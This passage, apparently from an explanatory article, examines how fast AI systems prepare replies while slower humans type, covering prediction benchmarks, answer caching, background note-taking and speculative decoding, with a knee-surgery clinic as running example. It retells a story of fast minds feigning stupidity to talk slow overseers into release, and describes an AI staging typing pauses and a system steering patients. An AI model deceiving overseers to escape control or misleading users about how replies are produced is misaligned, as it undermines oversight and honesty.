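# Prepared replies and live deliberation when a fast AI talks with slower humans

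## The speed gap and the kinds of prepared reply

A prepared reply is all or part of a reply that a speaker works out before the other person has finished saying what it answers. People prepare replies all the time. Conversational AI systems can do it on a far larger scale, because they generate words much faster than people read, type or speak them. In almost every exchange, the system has idle time while the person reads, thinks or composes, and it could use that time to prepare. The alternative is live deliberation, in which the speaker waits for the person's actual words and reasons from them.

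Suppose a patient who is deciding whether to have an elective knee operation types questions to the clinic's AI system. The system guesses that the next question will be "What are the risks?", but the patient asks, "What are the risks for someone on blood thinners?" The last five words change what a good answer has to contain, because blood thinners make bleeding a bigger concern in any surgery. Those words take about seven seconds to type at an ordinary speed, and by then a fast system could have finished a complete answer to the shorter question.

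### Tokens, reasoning and waiting time

A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, writes in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word, the ratio that *LLMersion* (2026), a paper on AI language tutors, uses to convert between the two. The model computes a probability for every possible next token from the conversation so far, picks one, appends it, and repeats the computation on the longer text. Ege Erdil (2024) points out in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so a data centre can serve many conversations at once but must produce each reply one token at a time.

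Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, listing considerations, trying out possibilities and correcting themselves. This text is often hidden from the user. It usually improves the answer, but the person has to wait while the model generates it. In *Don't Wait to Reply*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured this tradeoff on AgentClinic, a test in which a model plays a doctor who questions a simulated patient and then names a diagnosis. Two models of different sizes reached their best accuracy at about 400 tokens of reasoning per turn, which meant about four seconds of silence after each message. A third model, Qwen3.6-27B, diagnosed 35.5% of cases correctly when it answered at once and 46.7% when it reasoned first, while its average delay rose from 0.2 to 2.6 seconds.

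Four seconds is a short wait by current standards. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* lists response times for models at different reasoning settings, along with their scores on a general index of ability. Its figures from early November 2026 for one OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Terra, show how steeply the wait increases for a better answer. The last column converts each wait into the equivalent amount of typing.

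| Reasoning setting | Index score | Seconds before the reply begins | Words a person types meanwhile, at 40 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 1.0 | under 1 |
| Low | 29 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Medium | 38 | 4.1 | 3 |
| High | 42 | 20.7 | 14 |
| Extra high | 45 | 67.8 | 45 |
| Maximum | 51 | 289.3 | 193 |

Later that month Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum setting, as the most capable model available. It took 198 seconds to reach the first token of its answer. The phrase "fast AI" can therefore mislead, because these systems produce text very quickly but can be slow to produce a considered reply. That combination creates the temptation to prepare replies in advance.

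### The human pace

Spoken conversation leaves almost no room for a wait of that kind. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, put the typical gap between speakers at around 200 milliseconds. The gap varies by language. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* summarises a ten-language comparison of answers to yes-or-no questions, which found a mean of 208 milliseconds overall, 7 for Japanese speakers and 469 for Danish speakers. Planning speech takes longer than these gaps. Meyer (2023), in *Timing in Conversation*, reports that people in the laboratory need 600 to 800 milliseconds just to name a drawing of a common object, which suggests that in conversation they start planning while they are still listening.

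Listeners also read meaning into delay. Levinson and Torreira report that gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to come before unwelcome answers. In their example, a telephone caller asked whether someone would be in the office on Monday, heard two seconds of silence, and said "Probably not" himself. A model running at 100 tokens a second can write a 20-token sentence in 200 milliseconds, but 400 tokens of reasoning would take it four seconds.

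Once people start replying, they are much slower than the AI. Speech in the transcripts from *Preprocessing Large-Scale Conversational Datasets*, a study of recorded behavioural-health sessions, averages 2.17 words a second including silences, or about 130 words a minute. Other estimates for natural speech range from about 120 to 180. Typing is slower still. Wang and colleagues assume 30 to 60 words a minute, and *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) puts most office workers near 40. Silent reading is the fastest of these activities, at 238 words a minute according to *LLMersion*.

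Against this, Artificial Analysis clocked most of the leading models in November 2026 at between 50 and 140 tokens a second. Take 100 as a round figure and a message of 20 words. At 40 words a minute the person needs half a minute to type it:

20 words ÷ 40 words per minute = 0.5 minutes = 30 seconds

30 seconds × 100 tokens per second = 3,000 tokens

Those 3,000 tokens come to about 2,250 words, which the same person would need more than nine minutes to read. They are also enough for seven stretches of reasoning at the length that worked best in the AgentClinic test, so a system could think through seven different guesses about the message before it arrives. The system can generate 4,000 tokens if the person types slowly, at 30 words a minute, and 2,000 if they type at 60. If the person speaks the message, the system has only about nine seconds, enough for 900 tokens. These figures are for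 a single stream of text, and an operator willing to pay for more hardware can run several at once.

The calculation leaves out the time people spend reading the last answer and thinking about it, which can be the larger part of the wait. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of programmers working with AI coding tools, found that the median wait for the human was 1.4 minutes, while the median burst of model output lasted 5.7 seconds. Waiting for the person took up 92.3% of session time, though this surely included breaks such as lunch. With each pause capped at an hour, the human share was still 64.3%. A patient in a consultation will be more attentive than a programmer with other windows open, so the coding figures are probably near the upper end of how long an AI waits for a person.

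### The extreme case, and why speed is not capability

Discussions of very fast minds often go back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), in which the fast minds are human. The stars begin to flicker, one bit a second, and the bits form a series of pictures sent from outside the universe, ten years apart. An unusually bright humanity works out the physics of the senders' world from the first few pictures. It then concludes that the senders are rather dim, that they are running our universe as a simulation, and that people could talk them into letting humanity out. Whole generations plan each exchange. For the senders, only about half an hour passes while humanity studies their psychology and persuades them to grant internet access. The entire episode takes three of their days and half a billion human years, and the senders never suspect anything, partly because the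 humans take care to seem stupid.

That ratio is about sixty billion to one. A model writing 100 tokens a second is a little over a hundred times as fast as a person typing 40 words a minute.

People who explain AI risk to newcomers sometimes illustrate the speed gap with film. They show footage slowed down until the people in it hardly move, and ask the viewer to picture software running ten million times faster than a brain. The number comes from comparing the switching rate of transistors with the firing rate of neurons. It is a bad estimate of how fast a machine thinks, because a tick of a chip's clock does not correspond to any useful step of thought. Erdil calculated a limit of 50 tokens a second for the hardware of early 2024: an efficient matrix multiplication takes about 100 microseconds, and a typical model chains some 200 of them for each token, so each token takes 20 milliseconds.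 PyTorch's *Up to 580tps! New Speed Record of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on GPU* (2026) reports that a large open model reached 580 tokens a second for a single user in May 2026. This is more than ten times Erdil's limit, but still far short of the film's ten-million-fold speedup.

His broader objection has held up better. Speed trades against quality, so a rate of output means little without a measure of quality, and the Terra figures above show this trade-off within a single model. "Thinking speed" also depends on the task, and there is no speed to compare on tasks a system cannot do. Computers multiply integers some ten billion times faster than people do, while the discussion under Erdil's essay gives a roughly twentyfold advantage in writing text for the models of that time. On some tasks, humans have been faster. In 1997, a chess program on an ordinary computer needed far more thinking time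 than the best human players to match them.

Conversation also limits a fast AI because the person's words arrive at the person's pace. Yudkowsky's story comes with a lecture on how much a mind can extract from very little data, but he grants that one bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, and that a message carries no information about things it isn't correlated with. The same limits apply to the knee patient's medication. A system that has seen the patient's records, or knows how common blood thinners are among people of that age, can put the possibility on its list. Without such a clue, it can't work out which drugs this patient takes by computing more between messages, but it can learn this from the five extra words.

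Speed still matters. Gwern's essay *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025) argues that no law of nature limits thought to human speed, and that speed, precision and intelligence can substitute for one another. One of its examples is a robot hand that wins every round of rock-paper-scissors because its camera detects the opponent's move early enough for the hand to change its own. This belongs with live deliberation because the hand responds to the real move rather than a predicted one. The essay also recommends the opposite technique, planning for the user's most plausible answers while waiting for a reply.

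Faster models may still need prepared replies, because developers tend to use extra speed for longer reasoning. Celeris-1, the fastest model that Artificial Analysis lists, generates 1,581 tokens a second. It could write 400 tokens of reasoning in a quarter of a second, close to a normal conversational gap, but the leaderboard gives no index score for it. At its maximum setting, GPT-6.1 Terra appears to write about 30,000 tokens before it answers, and even Celeris-1 would need about 20 seconds to write that many.

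### What a system can have ready

Prepared replies differ in how much the system fixes before the person speaks, and in what can still change afterwards.

A stored answer is a finished reply that the system keeps for an expected question and sends when a similar one arrives. The clinic might hold a paragraph on the risks of the knee operation, covering infection, clots and stiffness, which a surgeon has read and approved. That review is an advantage over text that nobody has checked. However, the system can treat two questions as similar when they need different answers. The patient's question shares its first four words with the expected one, so a loose match would send the standard paragraph to someone who needed to hear about bleeding.

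A speculative draft is a provisional reply, or piece of reasoning, that the system keeps only as far as a later check accepts it. Wang and colleagues print two examples from one simulated consultation about a painful arm. In one, the model playing the doctor asked whether the pain got worse when the patient lifted the hand palm down. It had correctly guessed that the patient would say yes, though in slightly different words. The system kept all 113 tokens of its draft and didn't need to write any more. In the other, the doctor asked where the pain was worst. Both guesses placed it near the shoulder, but the patient said it was on the outer forearm, near the elbow. The system kept only 6 of the draft's 81 tokens, the beginning of a sentence about "the patient", and wrote 84 new ones in 0.84 seconds. A wrong guess like this delays the reply by less than a second, provided that the check catches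 it. For the knee patient, a good check would keep a general opening about surgical risk and discard the draft from the point where blood thinners matter.

In live deliberation, the system has nothing prepared. It starts reasoning about the question only after receiving all of it, including the detail about blood thinners, and the patient waits until it finishes. The reply still draws on what the model learned in training.

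These terms do not quite cover a position settled in advance but worded live. For example, a clinic might instruct its system to steer undecided patients towards the operation. When a patient asks about blood thinners, the system writes a new paragraph that explains how surgeons manage them and ends by saying that the operation remains a good choice. It would have reached the same conclusion whatever the patient had asked. This kind of prepared reply is the hardest to recognise from outside because it lacks the signs people rely on to spot a canned answer, such as stock phrases or a missed detail. Settling a position in advance can still be sensible, as with a rule that the system must never tell a patient to stop taking a blood thinner without the prescribing doctor's involvement.

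A single message can mix all of these, such as a stored paragraph on infection followed by a live one on bleeding, under a recommendation that someone fixed last month. The patient's case raises three questions about any such reply. The first is whether it fits what the patient asked, so that "for someone on blood thinners" changes the answer as it should. The second is whether it gives a false impression of how and when the system produced it. Timing alone can mislead. In *Who are you?* (2026), a study in which an AI imitates particular people in a chat, the researchers had the system pause for at least ten seconds and then show its finished reply at 40 words a minute, as if someone were typing. The third is whether the patient agreed both to a system that predicts their next words and, in the end, to an operation chosen partly because of what that system said. A reply can do well on one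 question and badly on another. A stored paragraph may fit the question perfectly but appear after a staged pause, and a live, candid reply may come from a system whose predictions the patient never knew about.

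## Predicting the next question and preparing for it

To prepare a reply in advance, a system must guess the person's next message from the conversation so far, which researchers call next-query prediction. In a clinic, "What are the risks?" is easy to predict because most people who face surgery want to know. It is much harder to predict that a patient will mention taking blood thinners, and that detail determines whether the prepared answer is useful.

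### How often the guesses are right

In *OnePred*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built NQP-Bench, to their knowledge the first benchmark dedicated to predicting a user's next message in open-ended chats with AI assistants. They hide the user's last message in a real conversation and have a model guess it from everything before. The conversations come from the logs of a commercial chatbot and two public collections, WildChat and ShareChat. Because people can ask for the same thing in different words, a panel of three language models grades each guess from 1 to 5. The model may offer three guesses, and only the best counts. The table shows how Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest predictor in the study, did on the WildChat conversations.

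| Grade | Meaning | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Same core intent, equivalent phrasing | 16% |
| 4 | Same intent, different phrasing | 22% |
| 3 | Same topic, different specific question | 25% |
| 2 | Same general domain, different direction | 22% |
| 1 | No meaningful connection | 15% |

Chen and colleagues convert the grades to a scale from 0 to 100, with 25 points for each step. Gemini's average is 50.7, though it matched the person's intent closely or exactly in only 38% of conversations, including exact matches in 16%.

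Even these figures apply only to conversations that already looked predictable. Simple rules, mostly a restriction to English, cut WildChat from 3.2 million conversations to 148,000. A language model then judged whether anyone could have inferred the last message from the earlier ones, and it rejected about 80% of the conversations as unpredictable. A second model reviewed the rest and rejected more than a quarter. Chen and colleagues also recovered some rejected conversations by cutting them back to an earlier, more predictable question. Three people who checked 400 of the verdicts agreed with 92% of them, so the filter seems to pick out real differences in predictability.

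A benchmark needs a filter like this because nobody can measure skill on questions that no one could foresee, but the filter makes the scores a poor guide to everyday use. Only about 14% of the cleaned conversations passed both reviews. If Gemini had made no good guesses on the rest, its rate across the whole set would be roughly 5% for close matches and 2% for exact ones. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because a model will sometimes guess right by luck and because the filter also removed conversations for other reasons, such as an unclear last message.

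The filter drops a conversation if the last message suddenly brings in private information. The benchmark would therefore leave out the knee patient's question unless the patient had already mentioned blood thinners.

A related weakness is that the grading scale measures how close two questions are, and two very close questions can need very different answers. Suppose the system guesses "What are the risks?" and the patient asks about the risks for someone on blood thinners. A grader could justify giving that guess a 3 or a 4. Chen and colleagues regard guesses graded 4 or 5 as good enough for preparing a reply, but if this one got a 4, the patient would receive a paragraph that leaves out bleeding.

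### What the predictor remembers, and how many guesses it needs

A predictor can read the whole conversation before each guess, but this gets expensive as the conversation grows, and long answers bury the few remarks that hint at what the person wants next. OnePred, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, keeps a short set of notes instead. After each exchange, the model reads its previous notes and the latest question and answer. It then writes new notes and its guesses:

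new notes, guesses = f(old notes, latest exchange)

The notes can't exceed 500 tokens, and the model never sees the earlier conversation again, so it loses anything it doesn't write down. In the fourteenth exchange, OnePred reads about 650 tokens, compared with more than 14,000 for a full transcript. It also predicts slightly better than it would from the transcript. With Gemini, the score on WildChat was 45.5 from the latest exchange alone, 48.8 from the full transcript and 50.7 from the notes. Raising the limit to 1,000 tokens lowered the score a little, apparently because the notes filled with unhelpful detail.

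Nobody can say in advance what good notes contain, so Chen and colleagues trained a small model by trial and error, rewarding it when its final guess came close to the real message. The model first learned to predict from full transcripts and then from its own notes. Training raised its score from 39.6 to 46.0, not far below Gemini's.

One example runs to 13 exchanges, in which the user asks about protein in food, then health conditions, recipes and finally collagen in the skin. The notes shorten the conversation from 17,600 characters to 338 but still record the shift from food to skin. From these notes, the model predicted the question "What foods are best for increasing collagen production?", and the user did ask which foods are best to increase it.

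The notes do worse when the next question depends on a detail from much earlier. On the easier questions that moved to a related topic, the full transcript scored 50.1 and the notes 46.8. Chen and colleagues blame the loss of specifics such as numbers and exact constraints. A drug that the patient mentioned once, ten messages ago, is that kind of detail, so a clinic that uses such notes should keep medication in a separate record that the model can't compress.

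Extra guesses help only a little. Gemini scored 49.2 with one guess, 50.2 with two, 50.7 with three and 50.9 with five. All the guesses come from the same model reading the same notes, so after the two or three obvious continuations it mostly produces variations on them. When the person's next message depends on something the conversation never revealed, a fifth guess is about as uninformed as the first. A fast system may have time to think through seven guesses while the patient types, but it will probably run out of good ones well before the seventh.

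### From a guess to prepared material

*Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes ProAct, a system that uses the idle time after each reply to turn guesses into prepared material.

ProAct starts by updating a lasting memory of the user, which includes a profile, facts and summaries of past conversations. A language model then uses this memory and the current conversation to propose things the user may need next, and gives each one a confidence score. ProAct discards any proposal that scores below 0.6 and keeps at most three. It can also add gaps it has found in its own memory.

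ProAct then decides which of these needs deserve any work. Each candidate need, z, gets a score:

S(z) = w_r r + w_g g + w_v v + w_τ τ

Here r is the need's relevance to the user, g is how much knowledge the system still needs to meet it, v is how much new material would add to what the memory holds, and τ is timeliness. A language model rates each from 0 to 100. The weights add up to 1 and default to 0.25 each, which makes S(z) a plain average. In Hu and colleagues' example, a user has just scheduled a project review for the next morning. Preparing slides scores 95, 80, 90 and 95, for an average of 90. Preparing an agenda scores 70, 35, 40 and 70, for an average of about 54, because old agendas in the memory already cover most of it. The threshold is 60, so ProAct prepares the slides and skips the agenda.

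For a need that passes, the system checks its memory and searches only for what is missing. It writes up the result as a short note and records the source of each piece of evidence.

Finally, ProAct decides what to do with the note. It calculates a second score by subtracting the estimated cost of interrupting the user from the note's estimated value and adding 50, with limits at 0 and 100. If the score is above 40, ProAct can push the note, which means showing it to the user immediately. It pushes only the highest-scoring note, queues the others above 40 for a later reply, and saves the rest to memory without alerting the user. In the example, the slide outline has a value of 88 and a cost of 22, so its score is 116, capped at 100, and ProAct pushes it. A summary of project risks scores 76 and waits in the queue. Because of the added 50, a note can interrupt the user even if its estimated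 cost exceeds its estimated value by nearly ten points.

S(z) has two gaps that matter in a clinic. It doesn't include the probability that the user will have the need, since confidence is used only as an entry requirement. It also has no term for the harm a wrong note could do.

### What the preparation achieved

Hu and colleagues tested ProAct on ProActEval, a set of 200 synthetic scenarios in 40 domains, from financial planning to museum collections. Each scenario has a sheet of invented facts and an ordered list of things the user needs to know. The list marks some needs as predictable once the assistant has dealt with an earlier one. After learning how much an employer adds to a pension plan, for example, the user will want to know how to enrol. A language model, GPT-4o, plays the user and asks about each need in turn, skipping any the assistant has already covered. A smaller model judges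 which facts the assistant has conveyed. The assistant sees the facts but not the list of needs.

The experiment compared ProAct with an ordinary assistant that does nothing between messages and with a version that uses idle time to search for background material without predicting what the user will need.

| Average per scenario | Ordinary assistant | Undirected idle work | ProAct |
|---|---|---|---|
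| Turns until all essential needs were covered | 8.11 | 8.04 | 6.91 |
| Questions the user had to ask | 9.14 | 9.04 | 8.08 |
| Share of claims without support in the facts | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| Extra tokens used | 0 | 69,800 | 111,800 |

The undirected version used almost 70,000 tokens with almost no gain, so background computation seems to need a target. When Hu and colleagues let ProAct search more, it anticipated more needs, but the conversations didn't get steadily shorter.

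ProAct cut the average conversation from 8.11 turns to 6.91, a saving of 1.20 turns (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.45). It is less clear how much of this came from prediction. A judge counted 1,572 predictable needs, of which ProAct anticipated 703, or 45%. Hu and colleagues also tried a simpler assistant that followed a published prompting scheme and had all the facts available at every turn. It anticipated only 32 needs by the same count, yet it finished in 7.15 turns, achieving most of the same saving. In a worked trace from the pension scenario, ProAct finished in six turns and the ordinary assistant in nine. Part of that saving came from ProAct's first reply, given before the prediction module had run, which explained without being asked how to enrol and when the employer's money becomes the employee's to keep. An assistant that gives fuller answers might therefore get a good part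 of the benefit without preparing anything.

Correct anticipation often had no practical effect. ProAct anticipated at least one need in 192 scenarios, but in 82 of these the user still had to ask at least as many questions as before. In a few cases the preparation made the results worse. An ordinary assistant covered all 14 needs of a user who was setting priorities for museum conservation, while ProAct covered seven, probably because the prepared material displaced what the user was asking for. ProAct did worse than average in health management, the domain closest to the knee clinic, where it cut the turns from 8.6 to 7.8 and anticipated about a third of the predictable needs.

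The background work also raised the average running time per scenario from 265 to 687 seconds, an extra 40 to 50 seconds per turn. That is longer than the half minute a person needs to type a 20-word message, although the time they spend reading the last answer could also be used for this work.

Hu and colleagues say that these controlled results come from a closed synthetic world and don't guarantee the same for real assistants. The largest limitation is probably that the designers wrote the predictable needs into the scenarios and required a minimum number of them. NQP-Bench removes most unpredictable questions from real conversations, and ProActEval builds conversations with many predictable ones. A clinic therefore can't use either benchmark to estimate how often its own patients will ask what the system expects.

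### Stored answers

Some operators prepare complete answers long before a conversation starts instead of guessing the next question during it. Park, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating LLM Inference with Precomputed Query Storage*, had a language model read documents, write 150,000 questions that people might ask about them, and answer each one. When a real question arrives, their system converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near one another, and looks for a stored question nearby. The search takes about 0.02 seconds. The live model starts its own answer at the same time and stops if the search finds a match, so a failed search doesn't delay the reply.

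The operator must decide how similar two questions have to be, and Park and colleagues tested the effect of loosening this requirement. They took questions from a standard reading comprehension test and scored each answer by its word overlap with a reference answer, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Similarity required | Questions matched to a stored answer | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22.5% | 0.570 |
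| 0.7 | 69% | 0.446 |
| 0.5 | 93% | 0.389 |
| No stored answers, same model live | – | 0.589 |

With strict matching, the stored answers were nearly as good as live ones, but they covered fewer than a quarter of the questions and cut the average wait by 17%. On two other sets of questions, they covered only 11% and 8%. With looser matching, nearly everyone gets a stored answer, but many people get an answer to a question they didn't ask.

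Embeddings capture what a question is about but often miss a condition that changes the answer. *SemanticALLI* (2026) describes this weakness in similarity-based storage generally. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested caching on 10,000 artificial shopping requests with much the same structure but different items and prices. GPTCache, a widely known tool for reusing answers to similar questions, returned a wrong answer every time it found a match, because no two requests were alike enough to share an answer. The paper's own method, which stores a small program that fills in the details of each new request, answered over 97% of the requests from storage, and about 2% of its matches were wrong. When the wording also varied, it answered fewer from storage and made more mistakes.

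That test was designed to be hard for GPTCache, and real questions do repeat. Cresta, a company that supplies AI to contact centres, reports that its system uses stored answers for about 40% of questions, replying in roughly 0.7 seconds. The figure is the company's own, but it is plausible because customers of one business keep asking about the same refunds and cancellations. A knee clinic is closer to a contact centre than to WildChat, where people could ask about anything.

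After the embedding search, Cresta also uses a language model to check that the stored question and the real one have the same intent, refer to the same things and include the same conditions. A question about technical support on the basic plan must not match one about the premium plan. The same check should separate "What are the risks?" from the patient's version. If nothing passes, the system writes a live answer, because Cresta considers a wrong stored answer worse than none. *MemBoost* (2026) explains more generally that a false match can give someone incorrect information, while a missed match only wastes a chance to save time.

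Some newer systems let the operator set a limit on wrong matches. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) credits vCache with introducing this idea and describes another system, FreshCache, that limits the risk of serving an outdated answer. A limit on the number of errors treats all errors alike, but a clinic would want a much lower limit for questions about drugs than for questions about parking.

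Nobody is waiting while the system writes a stored answer, so the operator can use a stronger model, let it reason for longer, and have a person review the result. In Cresta's system, staff can correct an answer by hand, and later automatic updates can't overwrite the correction without review.

### Preparing notes instead of answers

A system can also do useful work without committing to a reply. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) separate the material a model already has, such as a document or a patient's file, from the question that comes later. During idle time, the model draws inferences from the material that might be useful and writes an expanded version that includes them. When the question arrives, the model answers from the expanded version and needs less reasoning at that point.

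Lin and colleagues tested this by splitting mathematics problems into a situation and a question, which the model sees only later. In one problem, Alice and Bob take turns removing one or four counters from a stack. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The question is how many stack sizes up to 2,024 let Bob force a win. Before seeing it, a model could work out that Bob wins exactly when the number of counters leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 after division by 5. That result would help with almost any question about the game. For this one, the model then only has to count the sizes that fit, which gives 809.

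With this kind of preparation, the models reached the same accuracy with about a fifth as much reasoning after the question arrived. The preparation uses tokens, but several questions can share it. With ten questions about the same material, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5, assuming a token costs ten times as much when somebody is waiting for it.

The gain was larger when the question was easier to predict from the material, and it disappeared when the model had plenty of time to reason live. At the highest budgets for live reasoning, models without preparation did slightly better on school-level problems, and they also did better in a test on software changes. Lin and colleagues suspect that irrelevant material in the notes distracted the models. Newer models may cope better with such notes than the old ones tested here, but a patient who can wait a minute for a careful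 answer may still be better off without the preparation.

For the knee patient, preparing notes is safer than preparing a finished answer, because the system still reads the actual question before it writes. If the patient's file lists a blood thinner, the system can work out what this means for the operation before the patient asks anything, and its notes will help with questions about risks, recovery or painkillers. But errors in the notes can end up in the answer. Lin and colleagues told the model to rely on its notes without recomputing anything in them at the lowest effort setting, and to check them before using them at the highest. Checking them seems better in a clinic.

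*VoiceAgentRAG* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prepares evidence in a similar way for spoken conversations. While the user listens or thinks, a background process predicts three to five likely topics and fetches passages about them from a company's documents. For 75% of 200 test questions, the system already had passages ready that it considered relevant. This result is less impressive than it looks because the whole collection had only 76 passages and the process could fetch up to 50 in a single turn, so it could soon have most of them at hand. The system also counted a success whenever a passage was similar enough to the question, whether or not it contained the answer.

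An early version of the system filed each passage under the predicted question that had led to it. When a user asked about a discount for annual billing, the system wrongly matched this to its prediction about pricing and returned general pricing information. Qiu and colleagues fixed this by filing each passage under its own content and searching with the user's actual words. The system now uses predictions only to decide which passages to keep ready, while the user's question determines which ones the model uses.

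### When the prepared result has had less thought

Qwen Code, a programming assistant from Alibaba's Qwen team, predicts what the user will type next. According to the *Followup Suggestions* documentation for version 0.17.0, a short suggestion such as "run the tests" appears in grey in the input box about 0.3 seconds after the assistant finishes a reply. The user can press Enter to send it, Tab to edit it first, or type something else to dismiss it. Suggestions are on by default.

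A second setting lets the assistant carry out the predicted instruction before the user accepts it, so the result appears at once. The tool's settings page lists this setting as experimental and off by default. Running a command too early can do more damage than drafting a sentence too early, so the assistant works on a separate copy of the files and can use only certain tools, according to Qwen Code's *Prompt Suggestion Implementation Status*.

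The design avoids the matching problem. A user who presses Enter sends exactly the predicted words, so the prepared work answers the right question. But people may accept a suggestion they wouldn't have thought of themselves, which is a form of steering.

Qwen Code also switches off reasoning for all background tasks, even if the user has switched it on for the main conversation. According to the documentation, this avoids wasting tokens on reasoning that such tasks don't need. That is sensible for guessing that a programmer will run the tests next, but the setting also covers the work that the assistant does in advance. A user who has asked for careful reasoning can therefore get a result produced without any. This can make the result less accurate, as in the AgentClinic test, where the model diagnosed fewer cases correctly when it answered at once. Users can therefore tell little about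 a reply's quality from the fact that it was ready early, because stored answers can have more thought behind them than live ones, while Qwen Code's advance work can have less.

### A rule for deciding

A simple inequality can show when preparing a reply makes sense. It is an illustration, and none of the systems above uses it. Prepare when

p × V > C + m × L

where p is the chance that the person asks a question the prepared reply fits, V is the value of the time saved, C is the cost of the computing, m is the chance that the system serves the reply to someone whose question is close but needs a different answer, and L is the average harm when that happens. The left side is the expected benefit, and the right side is the expected cost. If the person asks something else and the system notices, the operator has lost only C.

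The table below applies the rule to the knee clinic and to a shop that prepares an answer about its opening hours. All the inputs are invented, including the value of time, which is $20 an hour, or about 0.55 cents a second.

| | p | V | C | m | L | p × V | C + m × L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop: finished answer on opening hours | 0.5 | 3¢ | 0.01¢ | 0.1% | $5 | 1.5¢ | 0.51¢ |
| Clinic: finished answer on risks | 0.4 | 11¢ | 1¢ | 0.8% | $50 | 4.4¢ | 41¢ |
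| Clinic: notes and evidence only | 0.8 | 3¢ | 1¢ | 0.01% | $50 | 2.4¢ | 1.5¢ |

Preparing the answer saves each of the shop's customers about five seconds. The main risk is that someone asks about a public holiday, gets the normal hours and makes a wasted trip, at a cost of $5 in the table. Preparing the answer is still worthwhile, but the margin is small and disappears if m rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, so even a shop should prepare a separate answer for holiday questions.

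A finished answer saves the clinic's patient 20 seconds, about as long as a current model takes to reply at a high reasoning setting. Setting m at 0.8% assumes that 2% of served answers are wrong matches, the rate the program-based method achieved on shopping requests. L is more of a guess. A patient on blood thinners who reads only the general risks could agree to an operation they would have refused, or arrive without having arranged what to do about the drug. Staff would catch most such cases before surgery. If they missed one in a hundred, and each missed case cost $5,000, the average harm would be $50. On these figures, the expected cost is about nine times the benefit. The finished answer would be worthwhile only if the clinic brought m below about 0.07%, or one wrong match in 1,500 conversations.

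In the same clinic, prepared notes and evidence work better than prepared replies. They save less time, because the system still has to write the answer, but they help with more questions. They are also safer because the model reads the words "blood thinners" before it replies.

Even with better estimates, an operator that applies the rule using only its own gains and losses will prepare too much. It pays C and gains at least part of V, through satisfied patients and shorter sessions, but most of L falls on the patient. The rule also shows that the clinic's effort is most useful in reducing m, since the clinic can't do much about L, and V is only a few cents. Comparing each prepared reply with what the patient actually wrote can reduce m a great deal.

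## Checking a prepared reply against what the person said

The strictest way to compare a prepared reply with what the patient wrote comes from speculative decoding, a method for making language models write faster. A process that uses little compute drafts a few tokens, and the main model accepts or rejects them by a rule that leaves the main model's output statistically unchanged. In 2026, researchers extended the rule to conversation, where the draft is a reply to a guessed question. They also loosened the rule, which matters most when the guess is nearly right, as in the knee patient's case.

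### The rule and its proof

A language model writes one token at a time, but it can score several existing tokens in a single pass. That pass takes about as long as writing one token, because the hardware spends most of the time loading the model's weights from memory. Speculative decoding takes advantage of this by having a small, fast draft model propose the next few tokens, which the large target model then scores all at once.

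The method comes from two papers that appeared within months of each other: *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022), by Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, and *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023), by Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues.

At each position, let q(x) be the probability that the draft model gave to token x, and p(x) the probability that the target gives it. The check accepts the drafted token with probability

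min(1, p(x) / q(x))

A token always passes if the target gives it at least as much probability as the draft model did. If the draft model gave it twice as much, it passes half the time. At the first rejection, the system discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the remainder, which contains only tokens that the draft model underrated:

r(x) = max(0, p(x) − q(x)) / Σ max(0, p(y) − q(y))

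The sum runs over all possible tokens y. Suppose that a reply begins "The main risk is" and that only three words can follow, with these invented probabilities:

| Next word | Draft, q | Target, p | Chance of passing | Share that passes | Added from the remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infection | 0.7 | 0.5 | 5/7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| bleeding | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| clots | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

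The draft model proposes "infection" 70% of the time, and the check accepts it five times in seven, which reduces its share to 50%. The check always accepts the other two words, "bleeding" and "clots". The method then replaces the rejected drafts, which are 20% of the total, with "bleeding" and "clots" equally often, so the final shares match the target exactly.

The same argument works for any p and q. The chance that the draft model proposes x and the check accepts it is

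q(x) × min(1, p(x) / q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x))

Add this up over all tokens and call the total β, which is 0.8 in the example. The check rejects with probability 1 − β. What x still lacks is p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)), which is the same as max(0, p(x) − q(x)). Because the p(x) add up to 1, these gaps add up to 1 − β, so r(x) is the gap for x divided by 1 − β. The total probability of x is then

min(p(x), q(x)) + (1 − β) × r(x) = min(p(x), q(x)) + p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)) = p(x)

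This holds at every position, given the tokens before it, so it holds for the whole text. A poor draft wastes time, but it can't make any reply more or less likely. Some systems always take the target's most probable token. The check then accepts drafted tokens as long as each matches the target's most probable token at that position, and the final text is word for word what the target would have produced alone.

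### How much time it saves

Each check yields at least one token. After a rejection the system gets the replacement, and if the whole draft passes, the target adds one more token of its own. Suppose that the check accepts each drafted token with the same probability α, independently of the others. A second token then arrives with probability α, a third with probability α², and so on. With γ drafted tokens, the expected number per check is

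1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

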